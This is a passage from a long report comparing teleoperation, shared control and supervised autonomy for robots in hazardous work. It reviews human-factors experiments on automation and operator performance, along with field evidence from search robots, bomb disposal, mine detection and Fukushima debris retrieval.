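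The −0.90 rests on little evidence, because only two of the six experiments tested people after a complete breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. One was the life-support experiment in the table. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, asked 56 engineering students to look after the simulated air supply of a space capsule. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, they had to find the fault, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand during the 60-second repair. Some students worked unaided. The others had one of three aids: a diagnosis of the fault, a diagnosis with a list of actions, or a diagnosis and a plan that the software carried out once the student approved it.

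Every aid improved performance and reduced workload, and the size of the benefit depended on the degree of automation. After the aid broke down, only the students who had used the most automated version had trouble managing faults by hand. Those who had been given a list of actions to carry out themselves did not. In this experiment, the harm began when the software carried out the actions, whereas the meta-analysis drew the boundary earlier, where software starts recommending what to do. For a robot arm, the safer reading is that the risk rises sharply somewhere between software that helps the operator see and software that moves the arm for the operator.

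Software that only interprets can still do harm when it is wrong. Manzey and colleagues found that students' tendency to accept an aid's diagnoses without enough checking did not depend on how automated the aid was. In two earlier experiments they review, 21% and 75% of participants followed a false diagnosis, and most of those who did had not checked the readings that would have shown it was wrong. A bomb technician could make the same mistake if her software outlined the wrong object.

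They also describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which airline pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for different responses. One aid showed the pilots where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were accurate, but when they were wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, especially if the aid had recommended a response. Many pilots followed the wrong recommendation even though they could feel the aircraft behaving in a way that contradicted it.

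Lorenz and colleagues found the opposite when they tested an aid that carried out its plan unless the person vetoed it in time (level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale). People who had used it coped better after a breakdown than people whose aid had only made recommendations. They had spent more time checking its diagnoses, perhaps because they knew it would act if they did nothing. Manzey and colleagues caution that differences in time pressure and practice make the result hard to interpret. It still suggests that what people do while the software is working matters as well as how much the software does.

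### Whether the trade-off holds for professionals

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that the pooled result comes mostly from students doing simple tasks. Only 4 of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and their results differed. More automation improved routine performance for airline pilots, made no difference for air traffic controllers or for military personnel in one simulation, and worsened it for military personnel planning drone routes. Of the four, only the air traffic study tested people after the automation failed, and it found no effect.

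They also doubted whether ranking systems by degree of automation is a valid way to draw such conclusions. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) explain why more clearly in a set of slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. They tried to rank six realistic nuclear-plant scenarios by how automated they were, counting the automatic devices at work, how long each was active, and how often operators stepped in. Almost any ranking was possible, depending on which of these measures they combined and how. The same difficulty arises when comparing a bomb-disposal robot that drives itself to a package but leaves the gripper to the operator with one that is driven by hand but closes its own gripper.

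The meta-analysis partly avoided this problem by including only experiments in which one version clearly had more automation than another. This meant the ranking didn't require comparing a machine that does all the interpreting with one that does a little of the acting. The ranking is defensible within each experiment, but it is much less useful to a buyer, who often has to make that kind of comparison.

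In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. The crews followed plant procedures with a computer system that offered four degrees of automation, the lowest being manual. During a test of the pressure-relief system, a valve stuck open. If the effect held, crews with more automation should have lost track of the plant and handled the fault worse. Jamieson and Skraaning found no such decline. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and workload did not change.

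Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because the valve had failed and the procedure software had not. Software that helps a crew manage faults should improve their performance when it keeps working. They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which was based on asking operators how important various plant readings were. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance when automation fails, and eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a real difference. Operators also reported more difficulty keeping track of the process as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues thought this deserved more weight.

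Jamieson and Skraaning maintained their conclusion in their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios to address the small sample, and again found that the degree of automation affected neither the crews' response times nor how well they did the task.

The objection about the valve is strong but incomplete. The procedure software stopped because the valve had not closed and it could not go on to its next step. Stopping at a fault the software cannot handle is one of the two kinds of automation failure, so the study is some evidence that trained crews can take over when this happens. But it doesn't cover software that gives a wrong instruction or makes a wrong movement, which was the failure that misled the pilots. The rise in situation awareness deserves less weight because of how the study measured it.

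Other nuclear experiments had similar results, though they also have weaknesses. Jamieson and Skraaning report that in a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on performance during failures. Most of the participants, though, were engineers who worked alone and could ignore the automation. In a later experiment, software took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators helped it through faults. The researchers examined 17 episodes in which operators had probably lost track, but did not find the decline in performance they had expected.

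This trade-off won't necessarily occur, so anyone choosing a system should test for it. Professional crews may avoid it because they have written procedures, colleagues who can notice what one person misses, and long experience of the plant. Even an expert technician supervising a robot alone from a van has less of this protection, and in that respect is closer to the students.

### Search robots with and without an operator

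Field robots provide a different test because their failures come from the surroundings and are not staged by researchers. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) examines 16 search missions modelled on the Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Teams of robots had to find objects such as ropes, helmets and a mannequin representing a survivor, and report each object's position to within five metres.

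Four of the missions were hour-long runs in a cave, which the researchers analysed afterwards. Operators had driven the robots by hand for only 3.6% of the time, mostly to send them to new areas. The researchers therefore tested whether the robots needed an operator at all by running twelve more missions, each 30 minutes long, on an outdoor course with ramps, stairs, barriers and dead ends. Two operators took part, each of whom had done about 100 runs before. They could redirect or drive the robots in six of the missions, and the robots explored by themselves in the other six.

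| Measure, six missions each | With an operator | Robots exploring alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance travelled | 9.5 km | 8.3 km |
| Average time to first find | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from a robot's detection to the operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |

The missions with an operator also went longer between safety-related events, which the researchers counted by how often someone pressed a robot's emergency stop. Hand driving can explain little of this, because operators averaged only about two minutes of it per mission. In the terms used here, they were supervisors who occasionally took over. For 70% of the time, they used what the team called directed autonomy, in which the robots moved by themselves but the operator assigned tasks or marked areas to search first.

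Much of the benefit of having an operator came when something unusual happened. On one course, an added obstacle left only a narrow gap. The robots exploring alone got stuck in the area before it, while in the matching mission the operator got them through. In routine conditions the two arrangements scored about the same, and in one pair of missions the robots alone found all 16 objects four minutes sooner. The laboratory experiments measured what people lose when they hand work to software that then fails. In these missions, the software handled the routine work well, and people helped by dealing with its failures.

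The operators had time to do so. A robot stuck in front of a gap stays there until the operator notices, but an operator has little time to catch a gripper slipping off a car door. The extra finds also took more mental effort, and the operators were slower to review what the robots had detected. Even after successful missions, they said they could not always understand why the robots behaved as they did, which would make it harder to recognise a mistake before it did damage.

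The nine extra objects are weaker evidence than nine independent successes would be, because one blocked passage can hide several objects. When the robots explored alone, the operator could confirm their finds but could not correct a wrong label or position, even if the pictures made the error obvious. Some of the difference may therefore come from better reporting rather than from how the robots were controlled. Each operator also did the mission with control first, so he had already seen the course when he reviewed the autonomous robots' finds, which may partly explain why those reviews were faster.

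People also oversaw the autonomous missions. The robots' detectors produced so many false alarms that a person had to check every detection, and a safety observer followed each robot with an emergency stop. The experiment can therefore show how much an operator adds to a search, but not how much harm the robots would have done if nobody had been there to stop them.

Robots would still fail without automation. Robinson and colleagues cite earlier research in which human operators contributed to more than half of robot failures. A team that drives everything by hand avoids automation failures but has to accept all the routine errors of manual control.

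### Who decides when to switch

If software is better at routine work and people are better at handling surprises, it makes sense to switch modes during the job. Switching helped in the navigation tests by Chiou and colleagues, but operators did not choose a mode based only on which was working better at the time. Some of the benefit therefore depends on habits and preferences that might differ in a trial with other operators.

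Alternatively, the robot can decide when to switch between manual and autonomous control. *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) compared this with letting the person decide, using a simulated office. Participants sometimes drove the robot and sometimes monitored it from a distance while it moved by itself, and they had a second task throughout. The researchers recorded completion times, collisions and performance on the second task, and asked participants about their workload, trust and awareness of the situation.

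When the robot triggered the switch between autonomy and hand control, the work was more efficient and people reported less workload, but they were less aware of the situation than when they triggered it themselves. Both conditions included autonomy and hand control, so the experiment compared who triggered the switch, not the two modes. People who decide to take control have usually noticed a reason to, but when the robot hands control to them, they have to find out what is wrong while already responsible for the arm.

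The awareness scores are self-ratings, and someone who has missed something may not know it. A team could check more directly by pausing the job just after a handover and asking the operator where the gripper is, what it is holding and why the software stopped. If the gripper is around a damaged fuel container, the robot should hold still until the operator can answer.

### Failures too rare to count

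A team can measure routine errors in a few days of trials, but automation failures may be too rare to show up. If a system completes *n* jobs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 jobs would take about 3,000 jobs without a failure. Experiments with a few dozen participants or a dozen missions are far too small to show this.

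Researchers can stage failures to measure how often people catch them. To estimate how often the software will fail, they need operating records, including records of the occasions when someone stepped in before any harm was done.

How a team stages the failure affects the result. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that seeing an aid fail had a stronger effect on people than seeing it work reliably. Someone who has just dealt with one staged failure is likely to be watching for the next, so the most realistic result comes from how each person handles their first failure, without warning, after a long run of normal work. Even that result may be too favourable, because participants in a simulator know that nobody will be hurt, and a session of a few hours cannot reproduce the loss of skill that may follow months of watching a machine.

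Much of this evidence also predates the robots now available and the software they run. The nuclear crews in the disputed study used a procedure system from 2002, and most of the experiments in the meta-analysis are at least as old as the search robots' predecessors. Many newer robots run on learned policies, programs that turn camera images into movements after training on many examples. When a procedure system cannot complete a step, it stops, and the crew can see that it has stopped. A robot running a learned policy may instead keep moving smoothly towards the wrong place when it encounters an unfamiliar object, which gives a supervisor much less to notice.

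A team considering such a robot can test for this by giving it a dummy package unlike any in its training examples, without telling the supervisor, and timing how long he takes to press stop after the arm first goes wrong. If the arm reaches the package before he presses stop, he would not have prevented the harm, however few errors the robot makes in routine work.

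## Bomb disposal: who drives, who identifies the device and who fires

Mistakes in a bomb-disposal job vary so much in severity that no single control mode suits every part of it. A robot that takes a wrong turn on its way to a package loses a minute, but one that fires at the wrong object may set off a bomb. A team therefore has to decide, for each function, whether to control the robot directly or supervise it while it acts on its own.

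In a typical job, the robot approaches the object, opening any doors in the way, and inspects it. Technicians identify the object and may use the robot's arm to move or uncover something. They then either have the robot place an explosive charge beside the bomb or fire a disruptor, which shoots a projectile or a jet of fluid at the bomb to break it up before it detonates. Finally, they confirm that nothing dangerous is left.

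The person at the controls may not be the one who makes the decisions. In the US military teams described in *The Quiet Professional* (Carpenter, 2013), team members give their opinions during the job, and the Team Leader decides how to deal with the device and what precautions to take. If the robot can't do the task, the Team Leader may have to put on a protective suit and walk to the device.

| Function | Who usually does it now | What a mistake can cost |
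|---|---|---|
| Approach | Operator drives | Lost time, or a stuck robot |
| Open doors | Operator works the arm | A stuck robot, or an explosion if the door is booby-trapped |
| Inspect | Operator moves the cameras and sensors | A missed component or second device |
| Identify | Technicians, sometimes with software | The wrong plan for every later step |
| Manipulate | Operator works the arm | A detonation |
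| Fire or place a charge | Team Leader decides, robot carries the tool | A detonation that nobody can undo |
| Confirm | Technicians, by camera or in person | People approach a device that is still live |

If the technicians misidentify the object, the operator can make every movement as planned and still cause an explosion. Mistaking a harmless bag for a bomb wastes an hour and destroys the bag, but mistaking a bomb for a harmless bag may kill whoever picks it up. A supplier's single accuracy figure for recognition software combines both errors, so it doesn't show how often the software misses a bomb.

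During the approach and inspection, the robot can usually halt while people discuss what they see. Once someone gives the command to fire, a supervisor has no time to intervene, so any oversight of the firing has to happen before the command.

### One device, possibly built to deceive

Improvised explosive devices are homemade bombs that need not follow any standard design. In National World's footage *New hi-tech robot dogs detect and defuse bomb threats*, a speaker at a UK trial says that "no two bombs are ever the same". The next device may be unlike any that recognition software was trained on, so the software's error rate on earlier devices is a poor guide to how well it will identify the next one.

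The maker may also want to mislead whoever inspects the device. Carpenter notes that attackers often watch a team at work so they can set off the explosive when it will do the most harm. People can be fooled too, but unlike software that only labels components, an experienced technician can ask why a device is so easy to see or why someone left it there.

Teleoperation suits bomb disposal, except where a grip can slip faster than anyone can react, because the operator has only one object to watch and can change the plan after each look. It also fits how teams check each other's work. Carpenter found that technicians have to describe a procedure aloud to their teammates before attempting it. Teammates who have heard the plan and can see the video are well placed to notice when the arm departs from it. A robot that made its own plan would need to show it to them just as clearly.

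Recent purchases are consistent with this preference for hand control. Fletcher (2026) reports an order for 34 large T7 robots for the US Navy and Marines, with deliveries due to start that year. Operators control the T7's arm from a distance, watch through several cameras and feel vibrations that give them a sense of touch. The arm can lift nearly 300 pounds (136 kg). The US Air Force bought 170 T7s in 2021, and L3Harris (2026), the manufacturer, lists the British and Australian armed forces among its other customers.

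The British Army also ordered 50 of the company's smaller T4 robots for £21 million, according to the UK government's announcement, *New bomb disposal robots for the British Army*. That is about £420,000 per robot, although the price may cover more than the machines. These orders show what armed forces are willing to buy, but the announcements don't include operator error rates.

### What technicians told Carpenter about their robots

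Carpenter interviewed 23 current and former US military technicians who had all worked with robots in the field. The interviews show what can go wrong when people drive the robots, but not which control mode is safer, because she excluded people whose only experience was with drones or fully autonomous robots.

The technicians valued robots mainly because they kept people away from explosives. "The reason why we're using robots is because they're expendable," one Army sergeant said. But many found the machines frustrating. A soldier described losing the connection for two or three seconds and losing track of which way the robot was facing. She had learned to stop, turn the cameras and work out its position before continuing. Another technician recalled robots that began spinning in circles on the way to a target, for no reason he could identify.

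A robot that loses its connection, gets stuck or becomes tangled in its own equipment could force someone to walk out and retrieve it. Any comparison of control modes should count these retrievals, because they expose a person to the danger the robot was meant to remove. A mode that greatly reduces either retrievals or handling errors could be safer overall even if it slightly increases the other.

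Many technicians described the robot as an extension of themselves or, as one put it, "of my hands". Another said he could recognise the attitudes of the person driving from the way the robot worked. This is a strength of teleoperation, because operators who think of the arm as their own should quickly notice when it does something they didn't intend. But the operator's skill also limits what the robot can do. The technicians reported little hands-on practice with robots in their initial training, and learned much of what they knew on the job.

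Some technicians named their robots and felt a sense of loss when one was destroyed. This could be dangerous if it made an operator reluctant to risk the robot, but the technicians said it did not affect their decisions. One said that if nobody knew what pulling on an object would do, he would much rather lose a robot than a person. He still preferred to keep a familiar robot, because each had its own quirks and he would have to learn a replacement's. Carpenter relied on volunteers' own accounts, and recruited many of the volunteers through other participants, so she would not have learned of any reluctance they had not noticed themselves.

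Better hardware could also reduce how often technicians have to approach a bomb. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Новий робот дозволяє саперам знешкоджувати вибухівку дистанційно* (2026) describes a humanoid robot called Roger from the startup Minerva Humanoids. Most bomb-disposal robots have one arm, so a technician still has to do some of the harder tasks beside the device. Roger's operator controls two arms through a virtual-reality headset, so a person still directs the most dangerous movements. Software handles balance, navigation and getting up after a fall, which would otherwise distract the operator. In October 2026 the company was still preparing for its first commercial pilots.

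### What the UK trials demonstrated

In February 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence announced the results of four days of trials led by its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). According to the ministry's release, republished by ASDNews as *New Robots Lead the Way in Bomb Disposal Innovation*, robots opened and closed doors autonomously, climbed stairs, inspected improvised devices and fired disruptors at them. Drones used AI to detect threats and people. One of the robots, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot, carried a disruptor into position, according to *Dogs of war* in the British Army's magazine, Soldier.

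The ministry described only the door opening and the drones' detection as "autonomous". It did not say who or what aimed the disruptors and gave the command to fire. A technician may have done both by remote control, although phrases such as "robot dogs that can defuse explosives" may suggest that the robots did the whole job themselves.

In staged scenarios, the trials showed that a legged robot can carry and fire a disruptor and that a robot can open a door by itself. The ministry expected the technology to make the work faster and less dangerous for operators, but it published no failure rates and no comparison with the tracked robots already in use. The drones and legged robots were not yet in service.

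Door opening is sensible to automate early. Door handles vary much less than homemade bombs, and a robot that misses the handle can usually try again while the operator watches. At a bomb scene, though, the door may be booby-trapped, so a person should decide whether to open it, even if software then works the handle.

### An airfield covered in munitions

Clearing an airfield after an attack is a different job because the team has to search a large area and then repeat a few similar actions at each munition. A runway 2 km long and 45 m wide, for example, covers 90,000 square metres and might have 200 unexploded munitions scattered over it.

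Software has an advantage in repetitive work, which tires people. Manufactured munitions follow standard designs, so developers can collect examples of each type and measure how often the software misses one. SERDP-ESTCP, a US defence research programme, warned that surveyors who carry detection equipment while monitoring it can wander off their path and collect poorer data, and that fatigue can make them inattentive to safety. An operator who drives a robot up and down a runway for days could have similar problems. If software drives, she can concentrate on deciding what each object is and whether to destroy it.

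In June 2026 the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland described a project with the US Army and Navy to automate much of this work. The team is adding sensors and computers to the MTRS Inc II, a widely used portable robot. The robot is meant to navigate by itself, detect munitions from a distance, make each one safe by placing a charge or carrying out another procedure, and then continue.

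So far this is an aim. APL was still building prototypes and running field experiments, and it reported no results for a robot that identifies a munition and places a charge by itself. The navigation draws on algorithms already proven in operations, but good navigation would not show that the robot can identify munitions or place charges on its own.

A British trial used AI to help identify munitions but kept people in charge of the step. According to the government's *Drones using AI to spot explosive dangers and help keep soldiers safe* (2026), Dstl placed dozens of replica mines and other munitions around an Army base in Essex. Over several weeks, small drones sent sensor readings to soldiers, who used AI tools to locate and identify the objects. Dstl also showed that it could quickly retrain the software to recognise new types of munition. It planned further trials but gave no figures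 for missed munitions or false alarms. Such figures should cover the soldiers' final decisions as well as the software's output, because people may accept a wrong identification without checking it.

### The Idaho mine-detection tests

The Idaho National Laboratory has published some of the most useful numbers for this kind of job, although its robots only found and marked mines. In the first test, in October 2005, US Army evaluators buried six dummy anti-tank mines in a 50-metre stretch of dirt road. For each run, an operator positioned the robot, set the height of its metal detector and started it. The robot then swept a lane one metre wide, marked the mines and the edges of the lane, and steered around obstacles by itself.

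Walton, Bruemmer and colleagues, in *Developing an Intelligent and Integrated Unmanned Ground Vehicle System*, report that the robot found 124 of 131 mines (95%) in 26 runs and gave one false detection. Six mines per run would make 156, so the total of 131 presumably excludes mines that the robot bypassed when it steered around obstacles. The robot took an average of 5.75 minutes per run, compared with about 24 minutes for a soldier in training. They do not report how many mines the soldier found, so the two can be compared only on speed.

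The lanes were less safe than the 95% figure suggests. In four of the 16 runs without obstacles, the robot marked a lane as clear that still contained at least one mine. It missed five mines in total across those four runs.

All seven missed mines were at or near the edge of the lane. Walton and colleagues attributed two misses to a wrongly set sensor height, two to a low sensor battery and three to sharp turns around obstacles. They blamed tactics rather than the robot, but a soldier walking down the lane would face the same danger either way. A supervisor might have seen nothing unusual, because a robot with a weak sensor can still follow its path correctly. Checking the battery and sensor height before each run could have prevented four of the misses, and overlapping the lanes might have caught others. Repeating the sweep with the sensor still badly set could miss the same mines.

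The test also shows roughly how much time human approval would add on the runway. At the robot's speed, one machine would take about 172 hours to search 90,000 square metres, whereas a person working at the trainee's speed would need 720. If the supervisor spent one minute checking each of the 200 munitions before the robot placed a charge, the checks would add a little over three hours, or about 2% of the robot's search time. Ten robots would finish the search in about 17 hours, so the checks would take up a much larger share of the job. That share would also rise if munitions lying on the surface were quicker to find than buried mines, as they should be. Even so, three hours is a modest delay for having a person check every irreversible step.

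### When soldiers chose their own control mode

In a later Idaho laboratory study, *CMMAD Usability Case Study in Support of Countermine and Hazard Sensing*, Walker and Gertman (2010) observed five soldiers and one expert in unexploded ordnance using the laboratory's robots over two weeks at a US Army test site. After less than 45 minutes of training, the participants used the robots to search for hidden metal and explosives among obstacles, and some also searched a culvert or a field of inert landmines. They could either drive with a game controller while software prevented collisions, a form of shared control, or click a point on a map and let the robot drive itself there.

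In one exercise, five participants could switch freely between driving the robot and letting it drive itself. Four preferred to drive during the search, even between targets, and all five used the controller to inspect a target closely. Afterward, four let the robot drive itself back, and the fifth said he had forgotten that he could.

The preference changed in the minefield, where the robot could recognise and mark mines by itself. Most participants preferred to set a destination and intervene only when necessary, and they rated this as taking almost half the mental effort of driving. Driving was harder there because they had to work out when the robot had finished each automatic sweep before giving the next command. Only three people took part, and bad weather and technical problems cut the exercise short.

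These choices match the contrast between an improvised bomb and an airfield. People wanted control when they had to interpret what they found, and were happy to delegate when the robot could interpret it for them. But the study measured preferences, workload and awareness, and did not report error rates for each mode. Every participant said they trusted the system, which is weak evidence that it was safe, because people can trust software whose mistakes they haven't noticed. Some of their complaints are more informative. One participant warned that the sensor arm moved sideways too fast to be safe near explosives. Another would not have used the minefield robot without a camera, because its map showed blades of grass as obstacles.

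Few, Versteeg and Herman (2010), in *Semi Autonomous Mine Detection System*, explain how an operator could supervise these robots. She sets a destination and follows the robot's progress on a map or by eye. If the detector picks up a suspicious signal, the robot pauses, scans the spot more closely and classifies the signal. If it finds a mine, it marks it and plans a route around it. The operator can overrule the classification or change the route at any time.

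The robot can also switch to a less autonomous mode when it can't continue, but only the operator can switch it to a more autonomous one. The robot therefore can't take over functions she has kept for herself, although it can still leave her with a problem to solve without warning. Few and colleagues doubted that any single system would work well in every environment, which is a reason to test a robot on the kind of ground it will have to clear.

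### The missing error rates

There is little public data on how error rates in bomb disposal vary by control mode. The Idaho figure covers one autonomous system that looked for buried mines, and there is no matching figure for a person driving the same robot. None of these studies or trials compares operators and autonomous robots under the same conditions on how often they misidentify a bomb, touch it by accident or fire at the wrong object.

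In *Development of a Test Bed for Evaluating Human-Robot Performance*, Scholtz, Theofanos and Antonishek (2006) set out to measure bomb-disposal robots and their operators together, because tests of the robot alone do not show how well people can use it in a critical situation. Twenty years later, much of the public information on this still consists of demonstrations and opinions. At the National Robot Rodeo in August 2026, bomb-disposal teams tried out equipment in realistic scenarios, with more than 85 items on display. NSWC Indian Head Division (2026), a US Navy centre for explosives technology, reports that the teams' feedback helps determine what the armed forces buy, but gives no error rates. Armed forces may hold better data that they keep secret.

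A team can collect its own figures by running the same staged jobs in each mode. For improvised devices, it should count wrong identifications, accidental contacts and the times someone would have had to walk to the robot. For an airfield, the most important figure is the number of munitions left in areas the robot marked as clear.

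## Nuclear cleanup: control inside damaged and contaminated plants

A technician in a protective suit can walk out to a stuck bomb-disposal robot as a last resort, but nobody can do that inside a damaged reactor. TEPCO, which owns Fukushima Daiichi, measured up to about 70 grays per hour in its survey of the plant's Unit 2 reactor (*Results of RPV internal investigation*, 2026). A gray measures the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of material. At 70 grays per hour, a person would receive a probably fatal dose in about five minutes.

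Robots last longer, but radiation gradually damages their chips and darkens the glass in their cameras. The operators' view therefore gets worse during the job, and it is usually poor from the start because cameras and lights have to enter through narrow openings. A robot that fails inside may also block the opening that the next one needs.

Nuclear cleanup is easier than surgery or bomb disposal in one respect, because there is usually no hurry. The melted fuel at Fukushima has been there since 2011, and it doesn't move while an operator decides what to do.

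### Slow work and accumulated dose

Retrieving melted fuel can be slow work. When TEPCO took a sample from Unit 2 in April 2025, the team confirmed at 10:00 that the device could reach the bottom of the containment vessel, and the gripper closed on a piece of debris at 10:52, according to TEPCO's *Completion of Fuel Debris Grasping Work* (2025). Stopping 100 times to wait out a one-second delay would have added less than two minutes. Delay therefore seldom rules out hand control in this kind of work, and moving cautiously has little downside on any single task.

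A machine absorbs radiation for as long as it is inside, though, even when it isn't moving. Japan's economy ministry (METI, 2025) published results from tests that exposed cameras for a Fukushima robot to about 60,000 grays in total. A camera would reach that total in 36 days at a steady 70 grays per hour, or in five and a half months at 15 grays per hour.

If a job needs 600 hours of operation and the robot stays inside overnight, operators who work six hours a day need 100 days. Two shifts that cover twelve hours a day need only 50, which halves the dose to the robot. TEPCO plans to lengthen its daily work periods for this reason. Software that moved the arm faster would also reduce the dose, so a slow control mode exposes the robot to more radiation, an effect that won't be apparent in a short trial.

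### How force feedback works

An operator with a poor view needs other ways to tell what the arm is touching. Many nuclear robots therefore use two-way teleoperation, in which motors in the handle push back against the operator's hand. In the usual design, the handle sends its position and the force of the hand to the arm, and the arm sends back its own position and the force of contact.

A simple version needs only the two positions:

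force on the handle = stiffness × (hand position − arm position)

While the arm moves freely, it keeps up with the operator's hand, so the gap between their positions is small and she feels little force. When the arm meets a wall, it stops, but her hand keeps moving. With a stiffness of 0.5 newtons per millimetre, moving 10 mm too far produces a push of 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a kilogram. Adding the measured contact force to the feedback lets her feel a touch before such a gap opens.

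Delayed force feedback can make the arm bounce against the wall. If the push arrives late, the operator's hand has already moved further, and the handle shoves it back. The arm follows the handle away from the wall, the push disappears, and she presses forward again. Designers can prevent this bouncing by lowering the stiffness, but hard surfaces then feel soft.

*Assessing tele-manipulation systems using task performance for glovebox operations* (Lopez Pulgarin, Tokatli and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier experiments on force feedback. In one, force feedback reduced the force that operators applied while putting a peg in a hole. In another, on a surgical task, it made trained surgeons faster but did not help novices. In a third, on steering needles, one type of control improved performance but increased mental effort and muscle fatigue. The evidence that force feedback makes contact gentler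 seems stronger than the evidence that it makes work faster.

### A robot arm compared with gloved hands

The same team, from the University of Manchester and the UK Atomic Energy Authority, then tested a commercial two-way system on a routine nuclear task, checking for contamination inside a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its wall. Workers move a radiation probe slowly over surfaces and must keep it close without touching them, because one touch can contaminate or damage the probe.

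Six trained remote-handling operators and one novice searched a 30 by 40 cm area divided into 12 squares. One to four squares held a liquid that set off a training probe as if it were radioactive. Each person did four trials. They worked first with a gloved hand and then with a Kinova arm, which they controlled through a Haption force-feedback handle while looking directly into the glovebox from half a metre away.

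| Average per trial | Gloved hand | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 96 s | 199 s |
| Clean squares reported as contaminated | 0.75 | 1.82 |
| Contaminated squares missed | 0 | 0.42 |

The arm took twice as long, and the probe hit the glovebox floor in significantly more trials. The misses matter most because they leave contamination that nobody knows about, while a false alarm leads to some extra cleaning. Practice is unlikely to explain the difference, since the robot trials came second, which should have favoured the robot, and people did not steadily improve over their four attempts.

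Force feedback did little to prevent the collisions. Operators could feel the weight of the 0.9 kg probe, but the system did not reproduce light contact well enough for them to notice it, so they all relied on sight. One participant pointed out that the handle also resists when it reaches the limit of its own movement, which feels the same as hitting something. Some collisions happened without the operator moving the arm, because it sometimes dropped suddenly when switched on near the floor. The researchers suspected that the controller was not compensating properly for the probe's weight. Hand control makes an unintended movement like this easy to recognise, but the operator had no time to stop it.

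The study covered only seven people and one commercial system, too few to establish how well teleoperation works in general. It compared the robot with work by hand, so it does not show whether autonomous software would have done better or worse. It shows that moving a worker away from the hazard has drawbacks, even with trained operators, a direct view and almost no delay. When told to ignore the radiation, all but one of those interviewed preferred the gloves.

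The researchers' proposed improvements amount to shared control. Software would hold the probe at a fixed height and angle and keep the arm from hitting the glovebox, while the operator chose where to search.

### The first samples from Fukushima Unit 2

Fukushima is a harder test because operators cannot look directly at the arm or reach in if it fails. Fuel from the plant's three meltdowns mixed with metal and concrete to form an estimated 880 tonnes of debris, according to Xinhua's *日本福岛核事故反应堆压力容器底部存在约3米大洞* (2026).

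TEPCO first tried to collect a sample in August 2024, using a telescopic device with a gripper on its end. Workers pushed it into the containment vessel with a series of pipes. Newsday reports that TEPCO had planned a two-week round trip. Nuclear Engineering International's *Fukushima extracts first fuel debris sample* reports that on 22 August workers noticed five of the 1.5-metre pipes were in the wrong order. TEPCO suspended the job for nearly three weeks. Soon after work restarted, two cameras on the device stopped working. World Nuclear News' *Fuel debris sample extracted from Fukushima Daiichi reactor* dates the discovery to 17 September. After replacing the cameras, the team grasped some debris on 30 October and completed the retrieval on 7 November, eleven weeks after the planned start.

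The first problem happened while people were assembling equipment, and the second was a hardware fault. Neither came from an operator's mistake at the controls or a failure of automation, so a different control mode would probably not have prevented them. A buyer who compares modes only by how well the arm moves would overlook the two largest delays in this job.

The second attempt, in April 2025, went more smoothly. After the gripper closed on the debris, the team still took until 20 April to pull the device back into its sealed box, according to TEPCO's *Status of the Second Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval from Unit 2* (2025).

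A METI progress summary (2025) gives the official weights as 0.693 g for the first sample and 0.187 g for the second. Together they come to 0.88 g, or one billionth of the estimated total. TEPCO took the samples for analysis, not to clear the reactor, but the figures show how far the work is from large-scale removal.

### A 22-metre arm that follows tested programs

On 2 October 2026, after four postponements, TEPCO began inserting a much larger robot. The arm is 22 metres long, weighs 4.6 tonnes and has 18 axes of movement, according to *The Project for Development of Technology for Detailed Investigation* (2026) by IRID, the Japanese research institute that led the project. The arm's design draws on those a British company had developed for maintaining fusion reactors, and manufacturing began in the UK in 2018.

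Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026) describes about half a year of work. The arm will first cut away rails and cables with high-pressure water jets and scan the inside of the vessel in 3D. TEPCO expects to start collecting debris in 2027, probably only a few grams.

TEPCO's July 2026 status report, *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval*, describes a robot arm whose control is closer to supervised autonomy than to direct steering, although news reports often call such machines "remote-controlled". Engineers wrote movement programs and tested them repeatedly in a full-size copy of the entrance. The operator uses a mouse to run the arm through a program while checking its joint angles, speed and camera pictures, as well as a virtual model that shows where the arm is in relation to its surroundings.

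The reason for this choice is that the arm passes through the entrance with a gap of only about 10 to 20 mm. If a straight 22-metre arm were off by a twentieth of a degree at its base, its tip would be about 19 mm out of place. Coordinating 18 axes by hand within that gap would make routine errors likely, while a program that has already worked in the copy can repeat the same path. The software doesn't have to interpret anything or choose a goal, so it has fewer ways to surprise the person watching.

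Operators still steer the robot directly where the task varies more. A second robot, which has two arms, sits in the sealed box outside the vessel. Operators watch a camera feed as they use it to change tools, replace cameras and pack the debris into containers. The nuclear operators told Louca and colleagues they wanted a similar division, with programs moving the arm through free space and a person controlling it when it handles objects.

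Cameras caused trouble again during preparations. Tests found that some of the arm's original cameras withstood less radiation than their maker had specified, and TEPCO could not get spares, according to a September 2025 METI document. The replacements met their specification but would not survive the whole planned dose, so operators will have to change them during the job. Tests also showed that the control program and virtual model could bring the arm back if every camera failed. However, the model shows only what was present at the last scan, so if a cut rail had since fallen across the path, the operator would still see a clear route on her screen.

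### When holding still is the danger

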